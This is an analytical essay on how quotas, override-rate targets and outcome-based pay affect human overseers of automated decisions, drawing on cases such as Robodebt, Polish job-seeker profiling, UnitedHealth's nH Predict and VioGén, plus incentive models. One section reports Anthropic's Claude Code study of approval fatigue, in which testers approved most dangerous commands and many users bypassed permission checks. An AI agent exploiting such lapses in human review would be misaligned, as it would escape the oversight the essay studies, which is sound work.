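Cigna sent its doctors monthly counts of their PxDx cases, but a quota is probably not the main reason they signed off so quickly. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that reviewing them manually would have required hiring many more medical directors. Doctors who sign without opening files catch almost no errors, even if nobody counts their signatures.

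### What Robodebt shows about targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme also produced more decisions than its staff could have checked. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year in which tax records and reported income differed. They read the file, contacted the welfare recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government could raise a debt from the tax data without confirmation from the recipient or an employer.

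*Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an Information Age article on the Royal Commission's findings about the robodebt scheme, reports that the department removed people from the process so it could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year. Keeping the old manual review at that pace would have required about 50 times as much staff time.

The EDPS, by contrast, describes employees who had to validate debt notices but let them through because their targets favoured volume. Both descriptions may be accurate for different stages of the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and lists four successive programmes, the first of which was manual.

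Accounts differ on whether individual employees had quotas. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* quotes a compliance officer who said the system would lead to mistakes. A government spokesman replied that employees who reviewed incomes did not have to meet weekly targets and that quality came first. He also said that the labour-hire firms supplying some of the staff put employees on "performance recovery plans" if they did not meet expectations.

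The 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) call for genuine consultation with frontline employees, better ways for them to give feedback, and a body to audit automated decisions, but do not mention quotas for individual staff. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence of what happens when an agency removes human checks to increase volume, but weaker evidence about quotas than the EDPS's account suggests.

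### Content moderators and hiring managers

Content moderators decide whether posts that an algorithm has flagged should stay on a social network. They typically get only a few seconds per item, and the job pays too little to attract people with legal training, according to a 2019 paper by Wagner that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes. Wagner concludes that they are employed partly to suggest human control where there is very little. The EDPS adds that many work for subcontractors and see violence and child abuse, often without psychological support.

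A few seconds may be enough to recognise a picture of a beheading but not to work out whether a post is a threat or a joke between friends. Neither regulator says whether the time limit comes from individual targets or from the number of flagged posts. Low pay and distress could also reduce the catch rate, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a quota in moderation.

Hiring managers can neglect some applications even when they have time to review others. In 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published findings on employers who use software to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, although most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions.

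In the ICO's example, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates get a real review, but the ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

The manager does not need a quota to behave like this. They have a job to fill, and once they have enough good green candidates, they seem to gain nothing by reading the red applications. If the software has wrongly marked an excellent applicant red, the manager never finds out. The total number of applications reviewed would hide this problem, because the wrongly excluded applicants are all in the files the manager barely reads.

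### Approval without a quota

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so programmers approve commands repeatedly even though they have no quota to meet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

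According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they object more often when a question is less routine, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

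Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it used commands known to be dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic developed to replace most permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

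Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, one would expect this decline if repetition wears down attention, and the rarity of dangerous commands may also have contributed.

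Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. The announcement omits how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so its 89% catch rate is not a complete measure of performance. But even after a large allowance for these problems, the testers' catch rate would still be low, and nobody had told them to approve a certain number of commands.

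Many users had found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In some workplaces, then, having to approve many requests may lead overseers to look for ways to switch off the review.

### Separating the quota from the volume

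If the manager dropped the quota of 1,000 sign-offs, the lone overseer in the benefits office could check 210 files properly but would still catch only about five errors. The other 790 refusals would stay in the queue. Those claimants would have to wait, but the manager would see from the backlog that the office was short of staff. With the quota, the overseer signs those 790 files too, and the office appears to have reviewed them.

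If signing a file unread takes a minute, the quota itself cuts the number of proper checks from 210 to 122, because the overseer must sign every file. It also gives the overseer a reason not to start a slow override.

A quota can do more harm in an office that has enough staff. The original five overseers have 175 hours a week, and proper checks take 167. If their manager began to rank them by speed and they cut each review to two minutes, they would sign all 1,000 refusals in about 33 hours. The office would lose most of its 25 weekly corrections even though the overseers had about 140 hours to spare.

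None of the real cases separates the two causes as clearly. The Claude Code experiment shows that people can miss most dangerous commands even without a quota, while Day's account shows how a target can pressure someone who wants to check carefully. To measure the effect of a quota, a deployer could give two groups of overseers equal hours and equal numbers of similar files, judge only one group by how many files they sign off, and re-examine a sample of each group's files.

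The remedy depends on whether overseers rush because of a target or because they have too many files. In 2022 the American pharmacy chain Walgreens stopped using pharmacists' speed in performance reviews, after some people alleged that the practice could lead to dangerous mistakes. Such a change helps if the target is the problem. If there are too many files, those that would have been signed off unread wait in the queue instead, and the deployer has to hire more overseers or reduce the number of files they must check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests working through the process several times with overseers to find out how long a decision takes them.

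Removing a formal target may not stop overseers from hurrying if they know that their manager values speed. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

The benefits office could still use sign-off counts as a warning. An overseer who spends ten minutes on each file can close at most 210 in a 35-hour week, so a manager can tell that someone who closed 1,000 spent less time than that on average, without re-examining any decisions. The office could question any overseer who closes more than 210 files a week, rather than treat that number as a minimum. A lower count would be little evidence of careful review, because an overseer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

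## When overseers are judged by how often they agree or override

A count of sign-offs doesn't distinguish approvals from changes, but most case software records which one the overseer chose, so a manager can also track the override rate and the agreement rate. In the benefits office these are 4.4% (44 of 1,000 refusals a week) and 95.6%. Neither figure shows whether the overseers changed the right refusals. If the manager sets a target for either rate, overseers may leave errors they notice uncorrected.

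### Why organisations track the rate

One reason is consistency. Two claimants with the same income should get the same answer whoever opens the file. If the five overseers take files from the queue at random, each will change about nine of their 200 refusals in an average week, and the number will usually fall between three and 15 by chance alone. An overseer who changes 40 is either applying a different standard or seeing something the others miss, and the manager needs to know which. Polish policymakers used the consistency argument in 2014, when they introduced software to sort job seekers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the policymakers criticised the old rules for leaving room for arbitrary decisions and presented the software's scores as objective.

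Overrides can also introduce an overseer's prejudices into the result. An officer might reverse refusals for claimants who remind them of themselves and uphold similar refusals for everyone else. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that organisations review and monitor overrides.

A third use of the override rate is to show whether overseers are checking decisions. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the overseers change nothing for a month, they are almost certainly not reading the files. If overrides doubled in the week after a software update, the office would also have good reason to look for a new fault.

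### The same rate from good and bad reviews

An override rate counts changes whether or not they are right. Suppose someone picked 44 of the week's 1,000 refusals at random and reversed them. Since 5% of refusals are wrong, about two of the reversals would fix errors and the other 42 would overturn correct decisions.

| How the 44 changes come about | Errors caught, out of 50 | False overrides | Wrong decisions remaining |
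|---|---|---|---|
| The overseers' usual review | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Random choice | about 2 | about 42 | about 90 |
| A review in which every change is right | 44 | 0 | 6 |

All three rows have an override rate of 4.4%. The number of wrong decisions remaining is E + O − 2C, where E is the number of errors the system made, O is the number of overrides and C is the number of errors caught. Each correct override removes a wrong decision and each incorrect one adds one, so reviewing reduces the total only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the benefits office, 25 of the 44 overrides (57%) are correct.

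A good overseer may have a low override rate. Someone who caught every error and made no false overrides would override at the system's error rate. Suppose the provider improves the benefits software until only five refusals in 1,000 are wrong. A perfect overseer would then change five. The office's usual overseers, if they still caught half the errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct refusals, would change about 22 and leave about 22 wrong decisions. They would override more than four times as often as the perfect overseer, but the office would do better to send the refusals out unreviewed, since only five would be wrong.

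*Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026) uses an economic model to study how to reward an analyst whose report later reviewers may change. The answer depends on S, the chance that a correct report survives review, and R, the chance that reviewers repair a wrong one. Agreement between the first report and the final one is evidence of careful work only if S + R is greater than 1. If reviewers approve everything, S is 1 and R is 0, so agreement is not evidence of careful work.

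Ye's model concerns pay for the person who writes the first report, not for the reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to an automated decision. In the benefits office, S is 0.98 and R is 0.5, for a total of 1.48. Of the 956 refusals the overseers uphold, 97.4% are correct, compared with 95% of all refusals before review. If an overseer overrode at random at the same rate, S would be 0.956 and R would be 0.044, for a total of 1, and the upheld refusals would be no more reliable than unreviewed ones. A deployer that cites high agreement as proof of a good system therefore has to show separately that its overseers catch errors.

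Setting a target for the override rate makes matters worse, whether the target is a maximum or a minimum. If the manager capped overrides at 2%, the overseers could change only 20 refusals a week. They would catch about 11 errors instead of 25 if they gave up good and bad overrides in equal proportion. If the manager required a rate of at least 10% to prevent rubber-stamping, the overseers would have to make 56 more overrides. If they picked these at random from the refusals they had meant to uphold, they would catch one or two more errors but leave about 97 wrong decisions in total, nearly twice as many as the system makes alone.

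### The overseer's private calculation

An overseer who weighs only the harm of each mistake would use the 25% threshold worked out earlier, for a wrongful refusal that does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. A real overseer also has to fill in the form, face the manager and live with the consequences of a mistake. They have reason to override only if

q × G > k + (1 − q) × B,

where q is the chance that the refusal is wrong, G is what the overseer gains by correcting a wrong refusal, k is the cost of any override in paperwork and the manager's displeasure, and B is what the overseer loses if the system proves right. Rearranged, the chance of an error has to exceed (k + B) / (G + B).

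The values below are invented and are measured in units of the harm done by one wrongful payment. The first row describes the overseer who weighs only the harm of each mistake.

| What the overseer takes into account | G | k | B | Chance of error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from wrong decisions only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Also paperwork and displeasure | 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Also blame if the system proves right | 3 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
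| Heavy paperwork and displeasure, no blame | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100% |

An overseer who has redone the sum for a refused €1,500 back payment is almost certain that the refusal is wrong and will reverse it in every row except the last. If a refusal depends instead on an ambiguous letter from a landlord, and the overseer thinks it has a 40% chance of being wrong, they will reverse it only in the first row. As pressure to agree increases, overseers therefore stop making corrections that depend on judgement before they stop correcting arithmetic.

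Judging overseers this way can also stop them from noticing errors. Opening the bank statement takes time, which is wasted if the overseer would uphold the refusal whatever the statement showed. An overseer who finds a clear error must fill in a form or feel guilty for not doing so, and can most easily avoid both by not opening the statement.

Many organisations require written reasons for an override but not for an approval. They want a record of why someone departed from the system, which is sensible, but the requirement makes overriding more work than agreeing. If the reasons take five minutes to write, an overseer who agrees with the system finishes five minutes earlier, whatever the merits of the case.

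Requiring reasons for every decision would make the paperwork equal for agreeing and overriding, but it would take as long as recording a first judgement on every file. The software could instead pick a tenth of the files at random and ask for reasons only after the overseer has decided, whether they agreed or overrode. The expected paperwork would then be the same either way, so it would no longer influence the decision, though the manager's displeasure still could.

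### Who takes the blame

The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that holding overseers accountable for incorrect decisions may discourage them from challenging an algorithm, especially in a strict hierarchy that punishes mistakes harshly.

An overseer who wrongly upholds a refusal can point out that the software reached the same result, but one who wrongly reverses a refusal has no such excuse. The reversal is also easier to find, since the office can list every override in seconds, while a wrongly upheld refusal may be discovered only if the claimant appeals.

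The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the person nearest to an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

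The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was distracted, so it is hard to call her blameless, but the accident investigators had also faulted Uber's design.

Elish's argument may give overseers a reason to override more, since they can expect blame for system errors they let through. In the calculation, that blame adds to G, because correcting the error avoids it. If the benefits office attached two units of blame to wrongly upholding a refusal, as it does to wrongly reversing one, the required chance of error would fall from 67% to 50%, still twice the 25% that would do the least harm. The calculation also assumes that the overseer can tell which refusals are doubtful. An overseer who cannot find out what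 the system did cannot avoid the blame by working harder, and agreeing with the computer is at least easy to explain afterwards.

### Job-seeker profiling in Poland

Several of these problems occurred together in Polish job centres. Software scored each unemployed person on 24 questions and used the score to assign them one of three profiles. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. About a third of people were given the lowest profile, which made them ineligible for most kinds of help, and they had no right of appeal. A counsellor's override was therefore their main protection against a wrong result.

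Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report, from ministry figures, that counsellors overrode the software in 0.58% of cases. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but very rarely did. They could accept a profile without explanation, but changing one required a written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes.

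AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the low rate, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, the local managers who discouraged or banned overrides also feared scrutiny from higher authorities. People at each level seem to have weighed the risks to themselves, and their decisions then constrained the people below them.

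Workload could explain much of this even if counsellors felt no pressure to agree. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. A counsellor with five minutes per person is unlikely to discover that a profile is wrong. No one has separated the effects of the workload and the written justification.

The 0.58% figure also doesn't show how many wrong profiles counsellors accepted. If the software had been wrong in 0.58% of cases, counsellors who caught every error would have produced the same figure. Other evidence makes such accuracy doubtful. In the government's own evaluation, 80% of local job centres wanted the system changed and 44% called it useless in their daily work. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination.

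The agreement rate was also misleading because counsellors could influence the result without overriding it, by choosing which of the software's ready-made answers best matched what a person had told them. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

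A counsellor who picks answers to get a particular profile leaves a record of perfect agreement with the computer. An overseer in the benefits office could do the same by entering a lower income and rerunning the calculation. The claimant might get the right decision, but nobody would learn that the software mishandles back payments.

The labour ministry had defended the system as a fairer and more uniform way to allocate scarce help. It advised counsellors to hide the list of answers because it feared people would tailor their responses to get a better profile. It also kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Two years later the Constitutional Court held that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

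### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of care

In Poland, paperwork, supervision and the fear of both put pressure on overseers to agree. An employer can also tell overseers directly what result it wants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

The American insurer UnitedHealth allegedly went further and set a numerical target for agreement. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of rehabilitation an older patient would need after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and had later narrowed the margin to 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the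 target applied to an employee's average rather than to each patient, the employee could still give one patient three extra days, but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need. Coverage decisions, it said, follow the rules of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. But an officially advisory tool can still decide the outcome if employees lose their jobs for departing from it, so the dispute depends on how managers used the target.

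Patients' families sued the company in Minnesota the same month. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. Even if that figure is correct, it does not measure the algorithm's error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

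### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spain's VioGén system, which covers most of the country, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. A police officer enters answers about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. They accept the software's level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms.

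That is almost the same agreement rate as in the benefits office, where the overseers catch half the errors. Officers who raised one score in 20 at random would also have this rate. To judge the officers, one would need to compare how often women were attacked again when officers left their scores alone and when they raised them. Even that comparison would be difficult, since a higher level brings more protection and may prevent the attack that would have proved the officer right.

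The *New York Times* reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These were grave errors, and officers might have prevented some of the deaths by raising the risk level. But the review can't be used to calculate how often a low rating is wrong, because it covered only women who were killed, and far more women with low ratings survived. Spain's Interior Ministry replied that killings are hard to predict because they are so rare, and maintained that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women.

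### Hiring and lending with a fair and a biased AI

None of these cases includes a group of overseers who worked with a better system, so they cannot show whether people agree more often when the advice is better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

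The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, which stood in for repaying a bank. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the person they picked had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

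The warning did not make participants more cautious. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. They picked the applicant whom the AI rated clearly higher only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, although the researchers had built the models from the same pool of applicants, which may have made the models look better than they were.

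The AI still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount in every group.

An employer who looked only at agreement rates would have seen no difference between the two groups, although only one was discriminating against women. Asking the overseers would not have revealed the difference either. According to the full report on the experiment, participants rated the two systems as equally fair, and those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

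The finding that overseers put their employer's interests before fairness comes from a much smaller part of the research. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with some of them. When asked about conflicts between fairness and company policy, they generally sided with the company. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

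Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is among the other 1,398 participants, and the experiment had no employer for participants to obey. The interviews do suggest how overseers could feel pressure to agree even without a target agreement rate. An employee who believes the system reflects company policy may see an override as disobedience. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer could provide it by stating that a wrong refusal is a failure even when it saves money.

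Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to test the AI beforehand and also audit the final decisions for bias after people have reviewed them. They also advise monitoring overrides, but this needs some care. In Poland, staff knew that only their changes would attract attention. If the benefits office re-examined all 44 overrides each week, it would find the 19 false ones but none of the 25 missed errors, and overseers would learn that nobody rechecks a file when they agree with the system. Re-examining 100 of the upheld refusals as well would turn up two or three missed errors in an average week, and overseers could no longer assume that a doubtful refusal they let through would go unchecked.

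## When overseers are paid or judged by outcomes

Outcome-based evaluation means judging or paying overseers by whether the final decisions turn out to be correct, which sign-off counts and override rates don't measure. But an office often can't observe the outcomes it needs to judge correctness, and when a system makes few errors, rewarding correct decisions gives overseers little reason to look for those errors.

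### The case for outcomes

In the benefits office, overseers could override 44 refusals a week in three different ways, which left 44, about 90 or six wrong decisions. The override rate was the same each time, but a manager who counted wrong final decisions would see the difference. An overseer judged by that count gains nothing by keeping overrides low to please a supervisor or by adding a few to look busy.

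Outcome measures also leave overseers free to choose how they work. An officer who hears that a local employer has made back payments can spend the morning on those files instead of giving every file ten minutes. And the office can build its priorities into the score. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the office can deduct three points for the first and one for the second, so overseers don't have to guess which mistake matters more.

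Research that didn't involve AI suggests that paying people for results can make them more careful. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, cite an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which people paid for performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people rewarded at random.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A claimant may take months to win an appeal, and a bad loan may take years to default. By then the provider may have updated the software and the overseer may have changed jobs. Holstein and colleagues count long delays among the main obstacles to paying people for good judgement when they work with AI.

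Even when results arrive quickly, luck can hide differences between overseers. Suppose one benefits overseer reviews 200 files each week in the usual way, while a colleague approves 200 without reading them. On average, the first leaves 8.8 wrong decisions and the second leaves 10. Each total typically varies by about three from week to week, so the colleague has fewer wrong decisions in roughly one week in three. Even if the office knew the correct decision for every file, it would need about a year to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

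Some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A loan officer judged by how many borrowers default can therefore improve their record by refusing every doubtful applicant.

In the benefits office, the bias is in the opposite direction. If one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the office learns of five of the 25 errors its overseers miss each week. It learns of none of the 19 false overrides, because claimants don't appeal when they are wrongly paid. An overseer judged by how many appeals the office loses could get a perfect record by reversing every refusal, including the 950 correct ones.

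Incomplete results can also stop overseers from learning how good the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person supervising a machine may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, because they learn the truth about only some cases and have too little reason to experiment with the rest.

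A deployer can fill the gaps by having a second official re-examine a random sample of files. This replaces the true outcome with that official's opinion, which may also be wrong, but the sample covers payments as well as refusals and does not depend on who appeals.

### The contracting paradox

Suppose the benefits office overcame all these obstacles and could learn immediately whether each final decision was correct. It pays the overseer a reward, R, for every correct decision. The overseer chooses how much effort, e, to put into each file, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and catches an error with probability e. The burden of this effort is equivalent to losing e²/2 in reward, so each additional bit of attention is more tiring than the last.

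A final decision is wrong only if the system makes an error, which happens with probability p, and the overseer misses it, which happens with probability 1 − e. The overseer's expected gain from a file is therefore

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

A small increase in effort raises the expected reward at the rate pR and the cost at the rate e. The overseer does best by increasing effort until the two are equal, so

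e = pR,

up to the maximum of 1. To make the overseer catch half the errors, the office needs pR = 0.5, or R = 0.5/p.

| | System wrong in 5% of files | System wrong in 0.5% of files |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed per correct decision (R) | 10 | 100 |
| Expected pay per file | 9.75 | 99.75 |
| Cost of the overseer's effort per file | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Errors caught per 1,000 files | 25 | 2.5 |
| Expected pay per error caught | 390 | 39,900 |

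The effort needed to catch half the errors costs 0.125 units and takes ten minutes in the benefits office, so one unit is worth 80 minutes of work. A reward of 10 is then more than 13 hours' pay for each correct decision, and a reward of 100 is nearly four weeks' pay.

The sums are so large because an overseer who does nothing still collects the reward whenever the system is right. At an error rate of 5%, effort can change the result in only one file in 20, and at 0.5% in only one in 200. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the two professors expect some firms to delay advanced AI, some to accept its occasional failures without supervision, and others to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

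The last response can make sense if the reward stays fixed, even though it sounds perverse. The share of final decisions that are wrong is p(1 − pR), which gives these results when R is 10.

| System's error rate | Overseer's catch rate | Wrong decisions left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 8% | 80% | 16 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 5% | about 5 |

If the provider cuts the software's error rate from 8% to 5%, wrong decisions rise from 16 to 25, because the overseer now misses half of the errors instead of a fifth. Further improvement lowers the total again, and at 0.5% the claimants are much better off than at 5%, although the overseer contributes almost nothing. The paradox is therefore a serious problem for a deployer that relies on the overseer to catch rare, very harmful errors, and a smaller one for a deployer that only wants fewer errors overall.

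### Whether a cleverer payment rule would help

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem extends far beyond a flat reward per correct decision. Their first theorem covers linear schemes, in which each correct decision adds a fixed amount to the overseer's pay. If the overseer values every extra euro equally, sustaining a given minimum level of effort requires expected pay of at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C depends on the level of effort. Each tenfold fall in the error rate raises this minimum pay tenfold.

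Another theorem covers every scheme that depends only on whether final decisions are correct and never pays less for getting more of them right. This includes bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other overseers. Under these schemes, expected pay must be worth at least C × log(1/p) to the overseer. This minimum also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but far more slowly. When the error rate p falls from 5% to 0.5%, log(1/p) rises by a factor of about 1.8. An actual scheme may cost much more than the minimum.

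Switching to spot checks saves the benefits office money on verification but not on pay. If the office verifies one file in ten and pays only for correct decisions among those, the overseer is a tenth as likely to earn a reward for each file. The office must therefore pay ten times as much per verified file to get the same effort.

Paying for whole batches is much cheaper. Suppose the overseer receives a bonus only if all 20 files in a batch are correct. At an error rate of 5%, a bonus of about 16 is enough to make them catch half the errors, and they earn it about 60% of the time. The expected pay is about 0.5 per file instead of 9.75. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the bonus must rise to about 105, and the expected pay rises to about 5 per file.

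The office could offset that increase with batches of 200. But it would then have to know the truth about all 200 files, and an overseer who realised they had made a mistake in the third file would have no financial reason to check the other 197. Batch size is also limited, and in Yin and colleagues' model each overseer has a set number of files. If the system were wrong once in 100,000 decisions, an overseer handling 200 files a week would encounter an error about once every ten years.

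The results also depend on a rule that pay can never fall below zero. The overseer's effort depends on the difference between their pay for a correct decision and their pay for a wrong one. If the office paid 0.4 for each correct decision and fined the overseer 9.6 for each wrong one, the difference would still be 10, but the expected pay would be only 0.15 per file. Few people would take that job. The overseer misses five errors in an average week, and in a week with nine missed errors they would owe the office money. Employers can threaten dismissal instead, but a dismissed overseer loses at most what the job is worth to them.

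Two related models suggest what employers may do when good checking becomes too expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds that better AI can force investment firms to pay staff more, because an investment becomes more likely to succeed even when a worker shirks. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) argues that a firm may stop paying for high effort and instead offer a poorly paid job that requires only satisfactory work. In this second model, that can happen even when careful work would create more total value, and it can leave both worker and firm worse off. In the benefits office, this would mean lower-paid overseers whose main task is to click "approve".

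A better way to reduce the cost is to tell overseers where errors are likely. The Wharton Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks it does badly. The benefits office's flag shows overseers where to concentrate. About 30% of the refusals it marks are wrong, so a reward of 1.7 per correct decision is enough to get an overseer to catch half the errors among them. Paying this for the 135 marked files would cost about 194 a week and catch 20 errors, while paying 10 per correct decision on all 1,000 files would cost 9,750 and catch 25.

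### Self-interest and conscience

The calculations assume that overseers care only about money and effort. Real overseers may also care about claimants or take pride in careful work, and these two motives have different effects when errors become rare.

Suppose the overseer values each corrected error at m, because someone receives money they need, and also gets satisfaction v from checking a file properly, whether or not it contains an error. The best effort becomes

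e = p(R + m) + v.

Like the bonus, concern for claimants (m) motivates the overseer less as errors become rarer, because both depend on finding an error. With no bonus and m = 10, the overseer catches half the errors when p is 5% but only 5% of them when p is 0.5%. The effect of pride in the work (v) does not depend on p, so v = 0.5 alone leads the overseer to catch half the errors at either rate. When errors are rare, a professional norm such as "read every file before signing it" should therefore work better than an appeal to think of the people harmed by mistakes.

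The Wharton Initiative says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The model doesn't require so pessimistic a conclusion, since a strong enough norm would solve the problem. But motivation may not be enough if people overlook rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and adds that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity.

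The model also assumes that the employer can't see effort. An employer that could see it would pay for careful checking directly, whatever the outcome. Software can record which documents an overseer opened, but some students in the spacecraft experiment opened all the relevant readings without taking them in. Holmström and Milgrom's solution, a fixed wage with no bonus, avoids distorting effort but relies entirely on the motives that the paradox leaves out.

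Finally, effort in the model only corrects errors. In the benefits office, reviewing 1,000 files corrects 25 errors but adds 19 false overrides, so it produces six more correct decisions instead of 25. The reward would have to be about four times as large to justify the same work. At an error rate of 0.5%, the same reviewing habits add more mistakes than they remove, so an overseer paid for correct decisions would do best to leave the refusals alone. That would suit the office too, unless a wrongful refusal did about eight times as much harm as a wrongful payment, so falling effort is not always a failure of the pay scheme.

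*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, let AI do it, or let AI do it and check the result. The gain from checking shrinks as the AI improves, and a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can switch the worker's best choice from careful checking to none, even without automation bias or any misjudgement of the AI. Two overseers of almost equal skill could therefore behave very differently, and a manager might not see a gradual decline in checking before it stops.

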